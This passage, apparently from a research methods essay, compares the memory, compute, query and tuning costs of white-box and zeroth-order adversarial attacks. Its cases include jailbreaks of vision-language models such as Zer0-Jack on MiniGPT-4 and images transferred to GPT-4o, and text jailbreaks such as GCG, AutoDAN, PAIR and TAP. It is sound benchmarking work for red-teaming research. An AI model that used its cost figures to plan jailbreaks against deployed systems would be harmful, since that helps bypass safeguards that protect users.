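The accuracy and compute results are weak evidence about attacks, because fine-tuning has to find weights that work for thousands of examples, while an attack only has to change one input until the model fails. The memory results are more relevant, because training adapters requires backpropagation through frozen weights, as a white-box gradient attack does. Panchal and colleagues also note that their software offered only one checkpointing setting, and that a finer one might reduce memory further but take more time.

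He and colleagues found a much smaller difference. One step of their method averages the gradient over a set of examples. They measured this step on 1,531 exam questions with Llama 3.2 1B. The zeroth-order version estimates each gradient from 30 random directions.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3.91 | 3.5 |
| With checkpointing | 3.21 | 7.5 |
| With offloading | 3.19 | 45 |
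| With both | 3.18 | 10 |
| Zeroth-order | 2.96 | 48 |

Checkpointing alone removes about three quarters of the extra memory, and adding offloading frees only 0.03 GB more. The zeroth-order version uses 0.25 GB less than checkpointing alone but takes more than six times as long. He and colleagues conclude that their method keeps a "clear memory advantage", but a saving this small matters only when the GPU is almost full.

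The 7.4 per cent difference between 3.18 and 2.96 GB is also small because both figures include about 2.5 GB of weights. Without the weights, backpropagation uses roughly 0.7 GB and the zeroth-order version 0.5 GB, a difference of nearly 50 per cent. Malladi and colleagues excluded the weights in one of their tests. For RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, they report 24.2 GB of additional memory for backpropagation and 0.33 GB for a forward pass, a ratio of 74. Adding 1.4 GB to each for 32-bit weights would lower the ratio to about 15.

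A binary gigabyte is 7.4 per cent larger than a decimal one, so comparing memory figures from papers that use different units could also create or hide the entire gap that He and colleagues measured.

### Batch size

Activations take more memory as the batch grows, but the weights do not. Panchal and colleagues used a batch of 40 texts, so their comparison overstates the extra memory backpropagation would need in an attack on a single input.

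Their results allow a rough correction for batch size. On Llama, the zeroth-order method used 1.26 GB for activations and 4.73 GB for everything else. If checkpointed backpropagation also used 4.73 GB for everything else, its activations took 6.93 GB, or 0.17 GB per text. With a batch of one, checkpointed backpropagation would use about 4.9 GB in total and the zeroth-order method about 4.8 GB, which would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.03. This assumes that activation memory shrinks in proportion to the batch, but it suggests that Panchal and colleagues' results are closer to He and colleagues' than they appear.

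He and colleagues' measurements show how quickly the ratio can rise. They compared several procedures for another step of their method, all on the same 2,000 examples. With Qwen3-0.6B, a procedure that handles examples individually used 3.1 GB with backpropagation and 1.9 GB without, a ratio of 1.6. A procedure that handles them in batches of eight used 15.8 GB with backpropagation and 2.0 GB without, a ratio of 8.0. After subtracting 1.2 GB for the weights, the backpropagation figure rises 7.6-fold, about the increase expected from processing eight examples at once. Neither backpropagation run used checkpointing.

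A large batch can also make a forward-only attack use more memory than a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues list about 26 GB for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, a text-only model. That is more than any of their white-box figures for a seven-billion-parameter model, even though AutoDAN needs no backward pass through the target. They list about 50 GB for GCG. Both attacks test many candidate texts in each iteration, but Chen and colleagues don't specify how many they ran at once.

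### Out-of-memory results

An out-of-memory error shows only that a program needed more memory than the GPU had available under the chosen settings. In Panchal and colleagues' experiments, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory with 40 texts per batch but worked with eight.

For the 70-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, Chen and colleagues report that the white-box attack ran out of memory on an A100 GPU, while Zer0-Jack used 63 GB. A100s come with 40 or 80 GB, so theirs must have had 80 GB, and the white-box attack could use at most 17 GB more than Zer0-Jack. A typical model of this size has 80 layers of width 8,192, so its activations should take about 3.2 times as much memory as those of the 13-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the 9 GB difference measured on the smaller model by 3.2 gives about 29 GB, enough to cause the error.

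Checkpointing would probably have prevented it. Even with 700 tokens, far more than MiniGPT-4 uses for an image, the saved layer inputs would take 0.9 GB and one layer's activations 0.35 GB. The white-box attack might then have fitted in about 65 GB, if it used the same weights as Zer0-Jack. Backpropagation would still have been possible with lower-precision weights, since Panchal and colleagues ran it through weights frozen at 4 bits.

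The missing white-box run also means that success rates cannot be compared on the 70-billion-parameter model, where Zer0-Jack succeeded on 92 per cent of one set of harmful requests.

Tests of the largest model that fits on a GPU are also coarse. Malladi and colleagues report that on a single 80 GB GPU, MeZO can tune a model with 30 billion parameters, 11 times as many as the 2.7 billion that full fine-tuning can handle. The next larger OPT model has 6.7 billion parameters, so a version of backpropagation that could handle six billion would have got the same result. The researchers counted a run as successful if it completed at least 100 steps without an error, but a longer run might still fail when it reaches an unusually long text.

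### Whose memory counts

All these figures are for models the researchers ran themselves. When the target is a remote service, the provider's hardware holds the weights and activations, and the attacker only needs to store the image and a random direction, each well under 1 MB. Chen and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through its API. They report a price of about $0.80 per example but no memory figure, which makes sense because the limiting resource was paid access.

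The white-box attack can't run in that setting, so Zer0-Jack's memory saving over it is irrelevant. The gradient-based alternative is to prepare the image on a surrogate model, which takes local memory. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, the white-box attack on a seven-billion-parameter surrogate would use 11 to 25 GB. The attacker therefore has to choose between sending many queries and owning a GPU with enough memory.

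Chen and colleagues also used Zer0-Jack to prepare images on MiniGPT-4, then tested them on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on 51.8 per cent of requests with these images, compared with 40.5 per cent with the original images. In this setup the search runs on the attacker's own hardware, so its memory use matters. But the attacker has MiniGPT-4's weights and could use backpropagation with checkpointing instead.

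An attacker may need local memory even if the target is remote and the attack uses no gradients. A rewriting model or judge with eight billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits if the attacker runs it locally. The target itself can also take up the attacker's memory if it is an encrypted model on the attacker's own device, like the one Suya and colleagues describe. The device has to hold the whole model and run every forward pass, so the relevant limit is the memory needed to run the model, and a white-box figure would not be useful to the attacker.

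## How to set up and report a comparison

A researcher can convert passes into FLOPs or calls into dollars after an experiment, but can't recover the original counts from a converted total. The experiment log should therefore record each resource separately, with one row for each input attacked.

| Resource | What to record |
|---|---|
| Forward passes | One per input, so a batch of 100 counts as 100 |
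| Backward passes | One per input, noting whether the program froze the weights and recomputed activations |
| Tokens | Tokens read and tokens generated, for each model involved |
| Target calls | Every response the target generates, including refusals |
| Time | Duration of the search, with the GPU and batch size |
| Peak memory | Allocated and reserved memory, with the precision of the weights |

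A wrapper like the one in *AttackBench* can count the passes without changing the attack's code. If the log also records when the attack first succeeds on each input, then for every row of this table except the last, the share of inputs broken can be plotted against the budget. A memory curve needs a separate run for each point, each with a different memory limit.

The horizontal axis needs a precise label. He and colleagues plot success against the limit on target calls per request, while Ehghaghi and colleagues plot it against the average compute used within a limit. The limit and the average use can differ widely because successful runs stop early. With a limit of 100 calls, TAP averaged 16.2 on Llama 3.1 8B.

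Both attacks should use the same inputs. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that results for a whole dataset were stable over five random trials, but results varied widely from image to image, mainly because of where the original image lies on the target's loss surface. Two attacks tested on different images may therefore get different results only because one set was easier to attack.

Each attack should also run until its success rate stops rising, as Suya and colleagues recommend. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) lists projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 as an upper bound, with 47.2 per cent success after 20 queries. The paper's zeroth-order attack succeeded more often, but could use up to 20,000 queries per image. That many forward passes take as much compute as 10,000 gradient steps if r is 1, so the result doesn't show which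 attack is stronger at equal compute.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a zeroth-order attack uses the two-point estimator with K directions per step and succeeds after Tz steps. It makes 2K·Tz forward passes. A white-box attack that succeeds after Tw steps uses the equivalent of Tw(1 + r) forward passes, where r is the backward-to-forward ratio with stored activations. The zeroth-order attack uses less computation when

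2K·Tz < Tw(1 + r)

Checkpointing adds about one forward pass to each white-box step, and the condition becomes

2K·Tz < Tw(2 + r)

In the MiniGPT-4 comparison in *Zer0-Jack*, the zeroth-order attack runs for Tz = 55 iterations and the white-box attack for Tw = 50. If K = 1 and each iteration is one patch update, the zeroth-order attack makes 110 forward passes.

| White-box program | Forward-pass equivalents in 50 steps | Attack with less computation |
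|---|---|---|
| r = 1, activations stored | 100 | White-box |
| r = 1, checkpointing | 150 | Zeroth-order |
| r = 2, activations stored | 150 | Zeroth-order |
| r = 2, checkpointing | 200 | Zeroth-order |

Which attack uses less computation depends on how much computation a backward pass is assumed to take. The outcomes are the same with 40 white-box steps, the lower end of the reported range. But if an iteration is a sweep over all the patches, the zeroth-order attack makes 5,390 passes and uses about 27 times as much computation as the white-box attack, even in the last row.

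Under these four conventions, a white-box step takes as much computation as two to four forward passes. A zeroth-order attack therefore always uses less computation if it makes fewer than two passes per white-box step, and always uses more if it makes more than four. In the example it makes 2.2, just above the lower limit, so the choice of convention determines which attack uses less.

The formula leaves out the test for success. In an attack on a classifier, each white-box forward pass already shows how the network labels the current input. The two-point estimator evaluates only neighbouring inputs, so testing the updated input after every step takes another pass, for a total of (2K + 1)Tz. With K = 1 and 55 steps, that makes 165 passes, which exceeds 150 as well as 100. Testing every tenth step would add only five. (When the test requires a generated response, as in an attack on a language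 model, both attacks need the extra computation.)

K and Tz must also come from the same run, because changing one can change the other. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) found that a simple zeroth-order method outperformed MeZO with less compute when it used larger batches, more directions and fewer steps. In contrast, when Panchal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, going from one direction to ten reduced iterations only from 8,700 to 8,400, so total compute rose almost tenfold, although accuracy also improved.

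In their measurements, an iteration of checkpointed backpropagation took about 1.5 times as much compute as a zeroth-order iteration with one direction. Backpropagation converged in 1,500 iterations, so the zeroth-order method had to converge within about 2,260 to break even. The paper's figures imply two different counts for the zeroth-order method, and even the lower one, 2,900, is above that limit. The method also ended with lower accuracy. In an attack, Tz and Tw should be the numbers of steps needed to reach the same success rate on the same inputs.

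### Counting failed runs

The 55 iterations reported for Zer0-Jack are an average over successful runs. Such averages flatter an attack that gives up on hard inputs. Suppose two attacks each try ten images, with a limit of 1,000 passes per image:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy images | Succeeds after 100 passes each | Succeeds after 100 passes each |
| Three hard images | Fails | Succeeds after 800 passes each |
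| One very hard image | Fails | Fails |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Average over successes | 100 | 333 |
| Average with failures charged 1,000 | 460 | 400 |
| Average over images both attacks broke | 100 | 100 |

Attack B uses no more passes than attack A on any image, yet averaging only over successes makes B appear to use more than three times as many. Counting the full pass budget for each failure corrects this.

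*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) reports the same reversal for PPBA, a random search over smooth, low-frequency patterns. On ResNet-50, under an ℓ∞ limit, the bandit attack averaged 409 queries over its successes and PPBA averaged 427. When Li and colleagues also counted each failure as 2,000 queries, the maximum allowed, the averages rose to 648 for the bandit attack and 481 for PPBA, because the bandit attack failed on 15.1 per cent of images and PPBA on 3.4 per cent.

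Averages that count each failure at the query limit are comparable only when the limits match. The supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts a failure as 10,000 queries, five times as many as Li and colleagues do. This count can also exceed the number an attack actually used. If attack A gave up after 200 passes on each of its four failures, it would have used an average of 140 passes per image instead of 460. That is fewer than B's 400, so a paper should report the actual number of passes together with the success rate.

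*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* handles failures by averaging query counts only over images on which NES, its weakest baseline, also succeeded. This stops an attack from looking worse because it succeeded on harder images. On CIFAR-10, this method of averaging raised the paper's reported reduction in queries relative to the bandit attack from 33 to 53 per cent. But the average ignores the harder images, and in the example it makes A and B look identical.

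Li and colleagues also report the area under the curve of success against queries. This area contains the same information as the average with failures charged the full budget. An image broken after q queries raises the curve from q up to the limit, so

area = limit − average with failures charged the limit

This gives 2,000 − 481 = 1,519 for PPBA and 1,352 for the bandit attack, close to the reported values of 1,519.6 and 1,352.7. Only the whole curve shows whether an attack succeeds early on easy inputs or late on hard ones, and where one attack overtakes another.

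Failed attacks can cost more in total than successful ones. Li and colleagues attacked 50 images on Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The 42 successful attacks took an average of 314 queries each, or about $20 in total. If the eight failures each ran to the 2,000-query limit used in the other experiments, they cost another $24.

### Charging for tuning

A reported attack usually runs with settings that somebody had to find. In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen and colleagues tried five values of h, the distance the estimator moves along a random direction:

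| h | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43% |
| 0.001 | 72% |
| 0.0001 | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 62% |
| 0.000001 | 11% |

Success peaks at a middle value of h, as the usual trade-off would suggest. That value gives the 95 per cent success rate in the paper's main results, and Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen it on the same requests used for those results. Choosing h this way could easily create an advantage as small as the two percentage points separating Zer0-Jack from the white-box attack.

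The search for h can take much more compute than the final run because bad settings fail more often, and each failed run uses every iteration it is allowed. Suppose the limit is 200 iterations and successful runs average 55 at every setting. With failures included, the best setting uses about 62 iterations per request, while trying all five settings uses about 590. An attacker who tunes on 100 requests and then attacks 10,000 adds only about six iterations to each, but one who attacks only the original 100 has to count all 590.

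Tuning should use different inputs from the test. Li and colleagues used 100 images to choose the number of patterns that PPBA searches over, then tested it on 1,000 others. They chose 1,500 patterns for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar service might have to repeat the tuning. At about 500 queries per image, trying each value on the 100 tuning images adds 50,000 queries, or 50 per test image.

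Giving two attacks identical settings does not tune them equally well. Chen and colleagues adapted ZOO to their task and ran it with the same optimisation settings as Zer0-Jack. They report 86 per cent success for ZOO and 95 per cent for Zer0-Jack. If those settings included the step length h, ZOO was at a disadvantage, because it changes one pixel value by h, while Zer0-Jack spreads the step over the 3,072 values in a patch, so each changes by only about h/55. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* sets a better example by searching for each method's learning rate separately. *AttackBench* runs nearly every attack with its default settings, which avoids favouring one attack through extra tuning but does not count the work that went into choosing the defaults.

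The white-box attack should also use any improvement to the zeroth-order attack that works with gradients. When Chen and colleagues added Zer0-Jack's patch-by-patch image updates to the white-box attack, it outperformed Zer0-Jack. A test of which optimiser is better should use that version and count its additional passes.

### Comparing at equal memory

To compare two attacks at equal memory, a researcher sets a memory limit and configures each attack to make the best use of it, since unused memory doesn't help an attack. The white-box attack can store as many activations as fit and recompute the rest, while the zeroth-order attack can evaluate more directions or more images at once. The researcher then plots success against time and against compute.

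Extra memory lets a zeroth-order method run several directions in parallel, which can save time but doesn't reduce the computation. In Panchal and colleagues' figures for fine-tuning Llama, checkpointed backpropagation used 11.66 GB. Five zeroth-order directions run in parallel would fit in that memory, at 5.99 GB for the first and 1.26 GB for each of the others. Whether they run in parallel or one at a time within 5.99 GB, the five directions take 1,444 TFLOPs per iteration, 3.3 times as much as backpropagation, and give exactly the same gradient estimate.

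A comparison should include the white-box attack both with and without checkpointing, because recomputation sometimes takes much longer than one would expect from counting passes. On a network with only 25,348 weights, Panchal and colleagues found that checkpointing cut memory from 243 to 184 MB but roughly quadrupled the time per iteration, from 2.46 to 9.80 milliseconds. Counting passes with r = 2 would give an increase of only a third. *Randomized Forward Mode* reports time and memory against both versions of backpropagation and treats the checkpointed one as the more conservative baseline.

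### When one attack dominates another

One attack dominates another if it succeeds at least as often and uses no more of any resource and less of at least one. This test doesn't require converting passes, seconds and gigabytes to a common unit. *AttackBench* provides an example among white-box attacks on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ limit. APGDt is a version of APGD that aims for several wrong labels in turn, and PDPGD and FMN are other gradient attacks.

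| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (s) | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGDt | 718 | 698 | 358.7 | 99.2% |
| PDPGD | 987 | 987 | 409.1 | 98.2% |
| FMN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 335.2 | 98.2% |
| BIM | 1,000 | 990 | 1,293.7 | 98.0% |
| APGD | 1,000 | 990 | 334.0 | 97.0% |

APGDt dominates PDPGD and BIM on everything listed, but not FMN or APGD, which finished about 24 seconds sooner despite making more passes. A gap that small may be timing noise, so a researcher should decide in advance how small a difference to ignore.

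A white-box attack nearly always needs at least slightly more memory than a zeroth-order one, and under the strict definition even a small difference prevents it from dominating, however much computation it saves. Setting a memory limit that both attacks meet removes this obstacle. On MiniGPT-4, with such a limit and with 95 and 93 successes out of 100 treated as equal, the white-box attack dominates because it needs less computation if Zer0-Jack makes 5,390 passes. If Zer0-Jack makes 110, the result again depends on r and checkpointing.

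The result can also depend on the success rate required. He et al. compared seven attacks that use a second language model, at thresholds of 30, 60 and 90 per cent success on Llama 3.1 8B. For each threshold, they found the fewest target calls an attack needed to reach it and the average number of calls to the second model at that point. ReNeLLM generally needed fewer target calls than PAIR but more calls to the second model, so neither was better on both measures. Within 100 target calls, six of the seven attacks reached 60 per cent and only three reached 90. Ehghaghi et al. assign an infinite cost to an attack that never reaches the chosen threshold, which keeps it in the comparison without inventing a number for it.
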